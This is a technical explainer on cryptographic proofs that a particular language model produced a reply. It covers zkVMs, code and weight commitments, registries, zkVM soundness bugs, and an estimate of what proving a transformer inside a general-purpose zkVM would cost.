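# Proving a full transformer forward pass without trusted hardware: how zkVMs and inference circuits work, and what they cost

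## What does a proof of inference prove, and to whom?

A proof of inference is cryptographic data that the operator of an AI model sends with the model's reply. The recipient can use it to check, by calculation alone, that the reply came from running a particular model on a particular prompt. Inference means using a trained model. A large language model does inference when it turns a prompt into a reply, one word fragment ("token") at a time, by arithmetic on billions of stored numbers called weights. Proofs of inference are part of verifiable computation, a field that studies how a weak computer can check the work of a strong one without repeating it.

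Most people use large models over the internet, with the weights on someone else's machines, and see only the text that comes back. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving inference, lists what the customer cannot tell from that text: which model produced it, whether the provider quantised the weights more heavily than advertised (stored them as coarser numbers, which saves money but can reduce accuracy), whether the provider cut the reply short, and whether the random choices made in generating it were really random. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) adds the reuse of stored replies to this list and notes that only contracts currently deter any of these practices.

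The company that sells access to a model may not have trained it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models statistically from their answers, assumes an adversary who controls the whole serving stack and may switch between the genuine model, a degraded copy and a cheaper substitute from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a routing service that makes the same substitution, and an attacker who tampers with the tokens on their way to the user. Reading the reply closely does little to reveal a substitution, since the wrong model can also give a good answer.

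Statistical fingerprints, a rerun of the model by someone else, or attested hardware (a chip that signs a statement identifying the code it loaded) can each supply some evidence. According to Solberg, only a cryptographic proof gives a guarantee that rests solely on cryptographic assumptions and that anyone can check, at any later time, without having the weights.

### The statement

The party that runs the model and makes the proof is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Both know the architecture A (the number and kind of layers and how they connect), the prompt x and the reply y. Both also know a weight commitment C = Com(W), a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights, which the provider published before answering. The weights W themselves stay with the prover. The claim is:

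*The prover knows weights W such that Com(W) = C and running A with W on x gives y.*

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presents an early proof system for language models in this setting and gives an example of where it matters. A law enforcement agency sends test prompts to a model in the cloud to see whether it produces illegal output. The agency needs to be sure that the company has not replaced the model's output with tamer text, and the company does not want to hand over its weights.

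The claim has to be that the prover knows a suitable W, because the existence of one would mean very little. A fingerprint has perhaps 32 bytes and the weights fill many gigabytes, so in principle countless other sets of weights share the same fingerprint. But nobody can find a second set in practice, so a prover who demonstrably holds weights that match C holds the published ones.

A working system needs a longer statement than this. Solberg adds the decoding policy (how random the choice of tokens is, how long the reply may get, which tokens end it) and a 256-bit nonce that the client picks. The seed for all random choices is a hash of the nonce, the weight commitment, the prompt and the policy, so the provider can't try seeds until it gets a convenient reply. The statement also has to include the stopping rule. Without it, every beginning of a valid reply would also be valid, and a provider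 could truncate answers and still prove them. The client also has to see the whole input, including any system prompt that the provider puts in front, because otherwise the proof is about a different input from the one the client knows.

Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment such as C binds the prover to particular weights, not to a marketing name, so someone other than the prover has to vouch that the name refers to those weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and recompute C, but customers of a closed model depend on what the developer published. A commitment to a program's code serves the same purpose for software in general.

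### Commitments and the four properties of a proof

A commitment must be binding, meaning that once the provider has published C, it cannot later pass off other weights as the committed ones. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 32 bytes, achieves this. Provers usually hash the data in a tree, so that they can later reveal one entry and show that it belongs under the published root. A commitment can also be hiding, meaning that C reveals nothing about W. To achieve this, the prover mixes random data into the commitment.

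A proof system should be complete, meaning that an honest prover can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts, and sound, meaning that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes bugs that break each property in zkVMs (virtual machines that prove the run of an ordinary program). Two zkVMs, SP1 and Pico, could not prove a valid three-line program that adds 7 and 3 and writes the result to a register that the processor's specification holds at zero. This completeness bug denies a legitimate user a proof but deceives nobody. An older soundness bug in RISC0, another zkVM, let a malicious prover forge what the program had read from memory and still convince the verifier. RISC0's developers have since fixed it. For a customer who wants to know which model answered, only soundness bugs are dangerous.

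A proof is succinct if it is small and quick to check compared with the computation, and some proofs are more succinct than others. Sun and colleagues report proofs under 200 kB, which a verifier checks in one to three seconds, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. That is a lot to attach to a chat message, but it is less than one per cent of the size of the weights, which the verifier never has to load.

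A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Soundness alone is enough for computational integrity, the guarantee that the output is the result of the stated computation. Zero knowledge benefits the provider, who can keep the weights secret while proving statements about them.

Sable's proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a few hundred encoded values from each column of weights, at random positions, and Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct the entire model by linear algebra from about 19,000 proofs. This does not matter for an open-weight model, but a company serving a closed model this way would gradually reveal its weights. The label "zkML" does not guarantee that a system is zero-knowledge. Lim and Yong follow custom in using it for the research area, but state that they make no zero-knowledge claim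 for their own prototype.

In NanoZK, the verifier and outside auditors learn nothing about the weights, but the provider sees the customer's prompt unencrypted, as in any ordinary service. Hiding the prompt from the machine that processes it requires other techniques, such as computing on encrypted data.

### Finite fields and arithmetic circuits

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with addition and multiplication that wrap around at p like hours on a clock. For example, an artificial neuron with weights 3 and −2 and inputs 5 and 4 outputs 3·5 − 2·4 = 7. In the field with p = 97, −2 becomes 95. The first product is still 15, and the second is 95·4 = 380, which wraps around to 89 because 380 = 3·97 + 89. Their sum, 104, wraps around to 7.

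Written as an arithmetic circuit, the neuron has two multiplications and one addition:

a = w₁x₁, b = w₂x₂, y = a + b.

The values a = 15, b = 89 and y = 7 form the execution trace, the record of everything calculated. The prover has to show that some trace satisfies all three equations and agrees with the public input, the public output and the committed weights. A language model produces the same kind of trace, but a much larger one. Solberg counts about 6 × 10¹¹ committed field elements for running 16,384 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter model.

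Wrapping can also hide a wrong result. With weights 3 and 2 and inputs 20 and 22, the neuron's true output is 104, which equals 7 modulo 97, so a prover could continue with 7 and still satisfy every equation. Solberg uses a prime slightly above 2.1 billion because numbers of that size fit in a machine word, which makes the prover fast. A single step in a transformer can add up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers and reach half a billion, so the system must bound every quantity to ensure that none wraps. zkLLM avoids this problem with a prime of about 250 bits, which is large enough for any intermediate value but makes the arithmetic slower.

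Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change with the order of additions. Proof systems use arithmetic in a finite field, which has no floating-point numbers, so the prover works with an integer version of the model, and the proof applies to that version. Sums and products are easy to translate into field arithmetic, but exponentials, square roots and rounding are harder, and much of the inventive work in this area is on how to handle them.

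### Random challenges and the Fiat–Shamir transform

A verifier would save no work if it checked hundreds of billions of equations one at a time. Instead, the prover encodes the trace in polynomials, so that a claim about many values becomes a claim that two polynomials are equal, and the verifier compares the polynomials at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the point is drawn from a field with N elements, a false claim passes with probability at most d/N. A small field such as N = 97 offers little protection, which is why Solberg draws the random points from an extension of the small field that has about 2¹²⁴ elements. The prover must commit to the trace before it sees the point, since otherwise it could choose false values that pass the check there.

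This process is interactive, because the verifier sends new challenges as it proceeds. The Fiat–Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in the 1980s, removes the interaction. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge. It cannot choose the challenge, because any change to an earlier message changes the hash. The verifier later recomputes the hashes to check that the prover followed this rule.

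The transform also makes the proof convincing to third parties. The record of a live exchange convinces only the person who asked the questions, because an outsider cannot know whether the two sides rehearsed it. A Fiat–Shamir proof is a file that a customer can pass to a regulator or a court to check for themselves, even years later.

However, a prover working alone can retry as often as it likes, changing a message slightly and hashing again. Solberg puts the soundness error of the interactive protocol at 2⁻¹⁰³, and a cheating prover who computes Q hashes raises it at most Q-fold. Even after 2⁶⁰ attempts, the chance of success would be at most 2⁻⁴³. This margin disappears when the challenge is used to choose between only a few possible outcomes. Lim and Yong use challenges to select which parts of a run the prover has to prove. In their measurements on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a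 cheating provider needs 12.5 milliseconds for each attempt to find a selection that misses its forgery. For this use, the challenge has to come from outside the provider, after the provider has made its commitment.

### The computation inside the proof

A forward pass is one run of the network from input tokens to scores for the next token. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model and Solberg's main test case, has 64 layers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. The pass begins with the embedding, which replaces each token with a row from a table, a vector of 5,120 numbers. Each layer then changes these vectors in two stages.

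Attention comes first. The layer normalises each vector, dividing it by its typical magnitude so that the numbers stay in a steady range, and multiplies it by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. A function known as softmax turns the comparison scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and the layer uses these fractions to form a weighted average of the values. In matrix form, with d the length of a query, this is

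softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

In every layer, the model does this in 40 parallel "heads" of 128 numbers each. It then multiplies the combined result by another matrix and adds the product to the original vector.

The feed-forward block then normalises each vector again, widens it to 27,648 numbers, applies a curved function, narrows the result back to 5,120 numbers and adds that to the block's input. After all 64 layers, a last normalisation and one more matrix produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model either takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Softmax, the normalisations and the curved function are a small share of it, but Zhaohui Wang notes that they have no direct form as an arithmetic circuit.

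Generating a reply takes many forward passes. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, since all of those tokens are known. It then produces new tokens one after another, a stage called decoding, because each token depends on the one before.

The prover can cover the prompt and reply in one pass, without repeating the slow stage, because the reply already exists when proving starts. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 200, the prover proves a pass over 1,199 positions, since the last token is never fed back into the model. It also shows that at each of the last 200 positions, the model's choice is the token that the customer received. This establishes that the whole reply is right, because each token is right given the ones before it. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) also certify the finished sequence in *DeepProve*. They argue that a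 circuit for the generation process itself would have to grow with the square of the sequence length or include a computationally demanding model of computer memory.

### Two designs

There are two ways to turn this computation into equations, and the phrase "full-inference zkVM" doesn't distinguish between them. A zkVM proves the execution of processor instructions. As zkSecurity explains, a developer writes a program in an ordinary language such as Rust and compiles it to a standard instruction set, nearly always RISC-V, and the zkVM produces a succinct proof that the program ran and gave a certain output. The equations describe a processor that fetches an instruction, reads registers, adds or multiplies, and writes to memory, so they stay the same whatever the program does. A language model would be one more program, and each of the billions of multiplications in a forward pass would need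 extra instructions for loading, storing and counting.

An inference prover has equations for tensor operations, the operations on whole matrices that make up a neural network, rather than a processor that runs instructions. It can treat the product of two large matrices as a single claim. Sun and colleagues built zkLLM this way because general-purpose proof frameworks often don't use the structure of language models and make limited use of parallel hardware, while tensor operations suit the graphics processors that run the models.

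The specialised design is less flexible than a zkVM, which needs only a different program to prove a new model. When Solberg extended Sable from Qwen2.5 to the newer Qwen3 models, two operations were missing: an extra normalisation inside attention and the routing of tokens to specialised sub-networks. Each needed its own exact integer definition and constraints.

Some systems use a general-purpose proof system without a virtual machine. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) adapts DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, to Kimchi, a proof system for arbitrary circuits. Although Kimchi is general-purpose, the resulting system is an inference prover because its circuits represent model operations such as matrix multiplication and normalisation. It splits these circuits into small segments and merges their proofs into one.

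### What counts as full inference

A proof of full inference covers every layer, from the input tokens to the chosen output token. Some published results cover less. Lim and Yong ran Llama-2-70B, split the run into 163 chunks, committed to the values at every boundary and proved five chunks: the first, the last and three chosen at random. If exactly one of the other 161 had been false, the probability of catching it would have been 3/161, just under two per cent. They state this limit, and a verifier can use the same commitments to demand proofs of more chunks, up to all of them. In NanoZK, Zhaohui Wang measured proofs of a complete transformer block only for vectors of up to 128 numbers. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768, and the times given for it are projections.

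In DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a proof of full inference must cover every generated token of a reply. They say zkLLM covers only particular components, such as softmax. Sun and colleagues present zkLLM as a proof of the entire inference process, and their protocol does trace a claim about the output back through the network to the prompt and the committed weights, so DeepProve seems to understate what zkLLM covers, at least in the design. Coverage of layers is separate from coverage of tokens, and a system can be complete in one and partial in the other. Solberg reports that FlashProve, Anthropic's system from November 2026, checks a single token by default, the one that greedy decoding would put after a window of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than greedy choice.

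## How does a code commitment tie an execution to a registered program?

A zkVM can prove an execution of any program, so a proof is useful only if the verifier knows which program ran. A code commitment identifies that program with a short fingerprint of its compiled code. Someone publishes the fingerprint in advance, and the verifier checks every later proof against it. RISC Zero calls its code commitment an image ID, and Succinct's SP1 calls it a verification key.

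### From source code to commitment

The developer first compiles the source code to a binary, a file of RISC-V instructions and constants. RISC Zero's component for handling these files, *risc0-binfmt 3.0.4* (2025), then builds a memory image, the complete contents of the virtual machine's memory before the first instruction runs. It copies the binary into an otherwise empty memory of 2³² bytes, adds a kernel (system software that runs beneath the program) and writes the starting address of each to a fixed location.

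The software then reduces this image to a 32-byte fingerprint called the image ID. It divides the memory into 4,194,304 pages of 1,024 bytes and hashes each page with Poseidon2, a hash function designed to take little computation to prove. It then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until it reaches a single root after 22 levels. Finally, it applies SHA-256 to the root and a program counter of zero to get the image ID.

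If a developer changes one instruction from an addition to a subtraction, one word of memory changes. This changes the hash of its page and the 22 hashes between that page and the root, so the image ID is completely different. Because the commitment is binding, a cheat cannot find another program that has the original image ID.

SP1 instead derives its code commitment from a verifying key. Succinct's *What is a zkVM* describes a setup step that takes the binary and produces a proving key and a verifying key for that program. In the source code of Succinct's *sp1-hypercube 6.2.4*, the verifying key contains the program's start address, a digest that incorporates the initial memory, a commitment to tables computed from the program before any input arrives, and settings for running untrusted programs. People register a hash of this key.

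The name "verification key" is confusing because the zkVM itself has another one. *Native proof verification*, a 2026 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, distinguishes the two. The circuit's verification key belongs to the virtual processor, and all programs on one version of the zkVM share it. The verifier needs this key to check that a program ran correctly, and the code commitment to know which program ran.

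### Running, proving and checking

The prover runs the binary and records the execution trace. RISC Zero's *Key Terminology* describes the trace as a rectangular array in which each row is a snapshot of the machine at one clock cycle. The proof establishes that the run started from the committed memory image, that each row follows from the previous one under the rules of the instruction set, and that the run produced the stated output. Because the instructions come from the committed memory, the prover cannot insert others.

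Long runs do not fit into one proof, so RISC Zero cuts the trace into segments and proves each separately. The verifier also checks that the memory at the end of one segment matches the memory at the start of the next. Succinct does much the same with pieces called shards.

RISC Zero packages the result as a receipt, which consists mainly of a journal holding the program's public output and a seal, the cryptographic proof. The receipt does not include the memory image, and the verifier must provide the image ID. A verifier who copied the ID from the prover's message would learn only that some program had run correctly.

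Inputs also need to be checked, because the program receives them from the prover's machine, which the verifier has no reason to trust. Only what the program writes to the journal becomes public, so an inference program has to write the prompt, or a hash of it, along with the reply. The customer can then compare it with the prompt they sent.

### Why a signature is not enough

Digital signatures are the usual way to identify software. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why they are weak evidence about what ran. A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key, so an attacker who copies the key can run malicious code and validly sign its output.

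A code commitment contains no secret, since the command-line tool in Succinct's *sp1-cli 6.0.0-rc.1* computes it from the binary file alone. An attacker who alters the program can construct a valid proof for the altered version, but that proof will not verify against the commitment that the honest developer registered. Lin and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that any change to the program makes it impossible to construct the proof.

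Because the commitment involves no secret, anyone who has the binary can run it and prove the run. The commitment therefore does not identify the operator. A merchant who wants to know whom a program is acting for needs further evidence, which Binding Agent ID attempts to provide.

### Binding Agent ID

Lin and colleagues consider an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, which buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. They want each side to be able to check which program the other is running and which person is responsible for it. Their model of a zkVM has five algorithms:

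- Setup(1^λ, param) → (pp, vk) generates public parameters and the circuit's verification key. Here λ sets the security level, and param includes the maximum number of steps.
- CommitProg(P) → C_P computes the code commitment of program P.
- Compile(pp, P) → (ArithDesc, MapIO) translates the program into templates for equations and a map of where inputs and outputs go.
- Prove(pp, C_P, ArithDesc, MapIO, x_pub, x_prv, y) → π runs the program on public and private inputs, fills the templates with values from the trace and produces the proof π.
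- Verify(vk, C_P, x_pub, y, π) → 1 or 0 accepts or rejects.

An accepted proof establishes that P(x_pub, x_prv) = y and CommitProg(P) = C_P. The verifier can run Verify without the program or the private inputs.

An agent's AgentID combines C_P with a hash of the agent's profile, the user's ID and a readable name. The profile is a configuration file that holds the owner's face template and the agent's security policies. Two people who run the same program therefore have different AgentIDs, and changing a policy changes the AgentID even if the code stays the same. The user registers the AgentID in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. In tests, registering an agent used 507,763 gas (Ethereum's unit for the work a transaction causes) and updating one used 128,837.

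Proving then takes place in phases, the first of which concerns the operator. A camera takes a picture, a neural network turns it into 128 numbers, and the zkVM proves that these are close enough to the stored template. The neural network runs outside the zkVM, so the proof covers only the comparison. Someone who controlled the machine and could read the template could submit it in place of the new picture's numbers, and the two would match exactly. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker can control the machine, so this phase is weaker evidence of the owner's presence than they suggest.

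In the second phase, the program hashes the local configuration file and proves that the result matches the profile hash on the blockchain. In the third phase, which repeats with every turn of the conversation, the agent receives a request, calls a language model, uses whatever tool the model selects and updates its record of the session. Separately, the user signs a credential that lists what the agent may do, and the merchant checks the credential's signature, scope and expiry date.

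### Recursion across turns

Proving each turn separately would show that the program computed each new state correctly, but not that each turn started from the state the previous one produced. An attacker could therefore reorder the turns, repeat one, or leave out the one in which the user had to authorise a payment.

Lin and colleagues close this gap with recursion. The program for turn k takes the proof of turn k − 1 as an input and verifies it first. If that check fails, the prover cannot produce a proof of turn k. The program also takes a hash of the previous state, which must match the earlier output. By induction, accepting the last proof means accepting the whole chain. This protects the order of turns within a session, but the public inputs that Lin and colleagues list don't include a number chosen by the verifier, such as the nonce in Sable, to show that the session is new.

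Recursion also makes the code commitment harder to handle. A program cannot contain its own commitment, because inserting it would change the binary and therefore the commitment. If every turn runs the same program, the program has to receive C_P as data. An example from Boundless, a service for zkVM proofs, passes the first program's image ID to the second program as data. The final verifier must then also check the C_P that the program received against the registry. Otherwise a prover could start the chain with a proof from a different program that outputs any history the prover likes.

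### What the proofs cost

Lin and colleagues ran their prototype on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory, using RISC Zero 1.0. The ratios below follow from their measurements.

| Phase | Execution | Proving | Proving ÷ execution | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 9 ms | 15.00 s | 1,667 | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.35 s | 2,412 | 28 ms | 488 KB |
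| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.14 s | 2,361 | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.68 s | 1,983 | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.29 s | 2,553 | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

In total, 73 milliseconds of execution took 162 seconds to prove, about 2,200 times as long. The first phase does little more than compare two lists of 128 numbers, so much of its 15-second proving time is probably fixed overhead that any proof would incur. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how long a large computation such as a transformer would take to prove.

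Checking the final proof took 93 milliseconds, longer than running the five phases, so a verifier with all the data could have repeated the work faster. The benefit to the merchant is privacy, since the face template and the configuration file never leave the user's machine.

The proofs also grew by about 250 KB with each phase, and the last was 5.2 times the size of the first. At that rate, a 20-turn conversation would end with a proof of about 5.5 MB. This growth contradicts the paper's appendix, which gives a constant proof size of 150 to 250 KB for any session length.

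The type of receipt probably explains this. Lin and colleagues used what RISC Zero's *Proof System Overview* calls a composite receipt, which contains a separate proof for every segment. A succinct receipt is a single proof for the whole run and takes extra work to make. A recursion program called lift verifies a segment's proof and produces a new proof that takes constant time to check. Another, called join, merges two of these new proofs into one, and the prover repeats it until only one is left.

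Proofs of earlier turns need a similar step. According to RISC Zero's *Proof Composition*, when a program requests verification of an earlier proof, the zkVM records the earlier claim as an assumption instead of running the verifier. The new receipt remains conditional until someone resolves that assumption. The prover can do this by recursion or by sending the earlier proof along, and the second option would explain the steady growth in proof size. The constant size in the appendix is therefore achievable, but the times in the table probably don't include the recursion it requires.

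### The language model is outside the proof

In Binding Agent ID, the agent calls the language model as a remote service over the internet, and the model's reply enters the proof as external data. None of these 162 seconds therefore went into proving the model.

Lin and colleagues use zkTLS to try to show where the reply came from. TLS is the protocol behind secure web connections. At the start of a connection, the server proves its identity with a certificate and the two sides derive shared session keys, which encrypt and authenticate everything that follows. In zkTLS, one party to the connection proves something about it to an outsider. The agent's program takes the recorded connection and the session keys as private inputs. It checks the certificate, derives the keys again, decrypts the reply, checks its authentication tag and publishes its hash.

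At best, this shows that a particular server, such as OpenAI's, sent a particular text. It doesn't prove the forward pass, so it doesn't show which weights produced the text or whether the provider had quantised them.

The protocol as written may not even prove who sent the data. Both sides hold the same session keys, and the server's certificate authenticates only the handshake, so whoever controls the agent's machine can invent a reply and encrypt it with a valid tag. Other zkTLS designs prevent this with a third party that holds part of the key or relays the traffic. Lin and colleagues give the keys to the agent but still conclude that an attacker could not forge the data.

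A provider could fill the gap by attaching a proof of inference to each reply, and the agent's program would verify that proof the same way it verifies its own earlier turns. The agent's developer could instead put the forward pass inside the committed program, but the model's weights would then need a commitment as binding as the one for the code.

### Where the weights go

The simplest way to fix the weights is to compile them into the binary. They become part of the memory image, so a single code commitment covers both code and weights, and changing one weight changes the commitment just as changing one instruction would.

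Memory limits this approach. RISC Zero reserves addresses from 0xC0000000 upwards for the kernel, which leaves about 3 GiB for the program, its weights and its working memory. At one byte each, 3.2 billion weights would fill that space, and Qwen2.5-32B has ten times as many. A 64-bit machine can address far more memory. L2BEAT, a website that monitors blockchain systems and their proofs, lists SP1's current version as 64-bit.

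Secrecy is another obstacle. Nobody can rebuild the binary of a closed model and confirm its commitment without having the weights.

Alternatively, the program can read the weights as an input, perhaps one layer at a time, and hash them as it goes. Without the hash, the provider could feed any weights to the registered code. The program can compare the hash with a value in its own code, in which case the code commitment still fixes the model. Or it can write the hash to the journal, and the verifier compares it with a registered weight commitment. One program can then serve many models of the same architecture, and a provider can publish the code while keeping the weights private. With either method, the zkVM must prove the hashing of every weight as well as the model's arithmetic. Sable's weight commitment is likewise separate from its description of the architecture, and FlashProve also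 has a weight commitment.

A reply depends on the tokenizer and the rule for choosing tokens, as well as on the weights and code. The tokenizer converts text to token numbers and back, and one with a different table maps the same numbers to different text.

| What has to be fixed | Weights compiled in | Weights as a separate input |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code and integer arithmetic | Code commitment | Code commitment |
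| Weights | Code commitment | Weight commitment, registered together with the code |
| Tokenizer | Code commitment, or a separate hash if it runs outside the proof | The same |
| Sampling rule | Code commitment; settings that vary by request, such as the seed, are public inputs | The same |
| Version | Registry entry that links the model's name and version to one commitment | Registry entry that links them to the pair of commitments |

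If the registry doesn't record which code belongs with which weights, a provider could combine approved weights with approved code for another version of the model.

### Who keeps the registry

In Binding Agent ID, each user controls the registry entries for their own agents. The contract checks that a request to change an entry comes from the owner, records the time and version, and keeps the history even after the owner removes an agent. But the owner proves this authority with a private key, and anyone who stole that key could register malicious code under the agent's name. Proofs from that code would then verify. Lin and colleagues say their system prevents code substitution even when keys are compromised, which is true for the agent's signing key but not for the key that controls the registry. The blockchain would still keep a public record of the change.

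Cryptocurrency systems already use registries of this kind. Taiko, a service that processes Ethereum transactions off the main chain and posts proofs of the results, keeps a list of trusted code commitments in its contracts. It checks two commitments for each proof, one for the program that processed the transactions and one for the program that combined the proofs. *Native proof verification* reports that a group of key holders approves upgrades to these contracts.

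L2BEAT's independent catalogue lists 23 programs for SP1's current version and marks three of them "Code unknown". For those three, a verifier can use the commitment to check that the same program ran each time but cannot find out what the program does.

Publishing the source code helps others check a commitment only if they can reproduce the commitment from that code. The same source can compile to different binaries on different machines, and Succinct's *Compiling Programs* warns that its ordinary build command may not give a reproducible result. For published programs, Succinct recommends compiling inside Docker, a tool that packages a fixed software environment, so that the binary is identical on every platform. Succinct's *Reproducible Builds* explains how outsiders can check SP1 Helios, a program that runs on SP1, by compiling the source with a specified version of the tools, computing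 the verification key and comparing it with the one in the contract. Axiom's *Reproducible build* says that using OpenVM, another zkVM, securely requires deterministic compilation, and names the exact compiler versions to use. For a language model, such a check would confirm the inference code and the sampling rule, but outsiders would still have to trust the developer's claim that the weights are the ones it trained.

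### Updates

Because the fingerprint depends on every instruction, it can change even when the program behaves exactly as before. *Native proof verification* lists a new compiler version, an updated software library and a patch to RISC Zero's kernel as causes of such a change in RISC Zero's image ID. For SP1, it also lists changes to the circuit. Someone who is evidently an SP1 developer disputes this in a reply in the same discussion, saying that SP1's commitments stay valid within a major version, apart from some security patches, and that most changes to the circuit do not affect them.

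The proposal would put a stable identifier in the public registry and use a proof to link it to the zkVM's code commitment, which could change while the identifier stayed the same. How to construct that proof is still an open question. Model providers would not have to register again after every compiler update, but customers would depend on whoever decides that two binaries count as the same program.

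The verifier also has to check the zkVM's version. The bug that let provers forge memory reads was in RISC Zero 2.0.0 and, according to zkSecurity, was fixed in 3.0.5. A verifier that still accepted proofs from the faulty version could be deceived even if the code commitment matched the registry. A model's registry entry therefore needs to list which zkVM versions are accepted and when an old one stops being accepted. A customer who kept a proof from the faulty version can no longer rely on it in a dispute.

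## What would it cost to run a transformer inside a general-purpose zkVM?

If the forward pass were part of the committed program, one proof could cover an entire agent, and its developer would not have to design any circuits. The obstacle is the number of instructions a transformer executes, which is several per weight for every token. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), a study of compiler bugs in zkVM programs, notes that the cost of a proof grows with the number of instructions executed.

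### The cost of one multiplication

Most of a forward pass consists of multiply-adds, in which the processor multiplies a weight by an activation (a number from the previous operation) and adds the product to a running total. Each one takes four RISC-V instructions: two loads, a multiply and an add. The processor must also advance the addresses and check whether the loop has finished. A good compiler does this once for every several multiply-adds, which adds about one instruction to each, for a total of about five.

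Every instruction becomes a row in the execution trace. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) explains that the equations for a row have to reproduce 32-bit hardware in a finite field, which wraps around at a different number. zkVMs typically split each 32-bit value into four bytes and check with a lookup table that each byte lies between 0 and 255. An addition therefore involves twelve bytes, plus the carries between them. Multiplication is harder because in a 31-bit field even the product of two 16-bit numbers can overflow, according to *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, a16z crypto's article on the zkVM Jolt. Most other zkVMs therefore multiply byte by byte, and the lower 32 bits of a product depend on ten of these small products.

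A single missing check can make a zkVM unsound. OpenVM split a 12-bit constant into two pieces but did not check that the upper piece fit in four bits. Wen and colleagues show that a cheating prover could therefore replace the constant 0xFFF with 0x1FFF and prove an execution that never happened.

Generality adds to the proving work, because any row might have to hold any instruction. *Jolt*, the paper describing the zkVM of the same name, counts about 50 RISC-V operations and estimates that the exclusive-or of two 32-bit values alone takes about 100 gates in a conventional circuit. The Jolt zkVM avoids much of this work by looking up each instruction's result in a structured table.

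If a row holds 50 committed field elements, one multiply-add requires 250 committed elements. Sable commits to 6 × 10¹¹ elements for 16,384 tokens, or about one for every 900 multiply-adds. It needs far fewer per multiply-add because an inference prover does not have to commit to each product and partial sum.

### Checking memory

The row for a load instruction contains a value supposedly read from a certain address. The equations for that row cannot confirm this because the program may have stored the value millions of rows earlier, so zkVMs check memory separately.

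In one common method, each memory cell has a record (a, v, t) of its address, its value and the time of its last access. Every access removes the current record and inserts a new one with the current time. Once the initial and final contents of memory are included, the removed records must be exactly the inserted ones. To check this, the prover uses two random challenges, α and γ, to turn each record into the number γ − a − αv − α²t. It then computes the product of these numbers over the removed records and over the inserted records, and the two products must be equal. If address 40 has held 7 since time 3 and the prover claims that a load returned 9, it removes a record (40, 9, 3) that was never inserted, and the products almost certainly differ. A further check ensures that each removed record is older than the access that removes it.

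Registers need the same treatment. Airbender, a zkVM from the blockchain project ZKsync, keeps its registers in ordinary memory, so one multiply-add makes 14 memory accesses. Each of its two loads makes three, to read an address register, read the data and write another register. The multiplication and the addition each access three registers, and the address update accesses two.

Jolt replaces the products with a method called Twist and Shout, which uses sumcheck, a protocol for checking large sums. a16z crypto reports that Jolt became about six times as fast within months of work to integrate the method. The prover still needs just under 100,000 processor cycles for each RISC-V cycle, and a16z crypto estimates that other zkVMs need around a million.

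### Segments and recursion

Running an 8-billion-parameter model for one token produces an execution trace of 40 billion rows. At 50 four-byte elements per row, the trace would fill 8 terabytes, far more than any GPU can hold. Airbender splits the trace into segments of about 4 million cycles, so this token would need about 10,000 segment proofs, which the prover would then merge by recursion.

Merging the proofs takes considerable time. On one H100, a data-centre GPU, ZKsync measured 21.8 million cycles per second for the first round of proofs, but 8.5 million when it included recursion, the merging step.

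Other designs try to reduce memory use directly. Jolt's developers plan a "streaming" prover that would handle runs of any length in under 2 GB without recursion. Ligetron proves programs in WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that web browsers can run. Hash-based proofs encode the trace with an error-correcting code, and a fast encoder for a strong code normally needs memory in proportion to the whole message (Venkitasubramaniam, *Ligetron*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the US standards agency NIST). According to the abstract of the original *Ligetron* paper, the system uses the richer structure of WebAssembly programs to save space and scales to billions of gates.

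Using less memory makes long runs possible on small devices, but the prover still has to process every instruction. The Block's *ZKP tech startup Ligero raises $4 million seed round* (2025) reported that Ligero, the company behind Ligetron, claimed 66 times faster language-model inference than its competitors. The claim comes without a model, a sequence length or a time in seconds, so it is little help in estimating how long a transformer would take to prove.

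### An estimate

The following is an original estimate and not a published measurement. Let k be the number of instructions per multiply-add, N the number of active parameters (the weights that each token uses), T the number of tokens and f the number of instructions proved per second. Then

time = k × N × T / f.

With k = 5 and ZKsync's 2025 figure of 21.8 million cycles per second, proving GPT-2 (124 million parameters) takes about 28 seconds per token. Proving an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 31 minutes per token.

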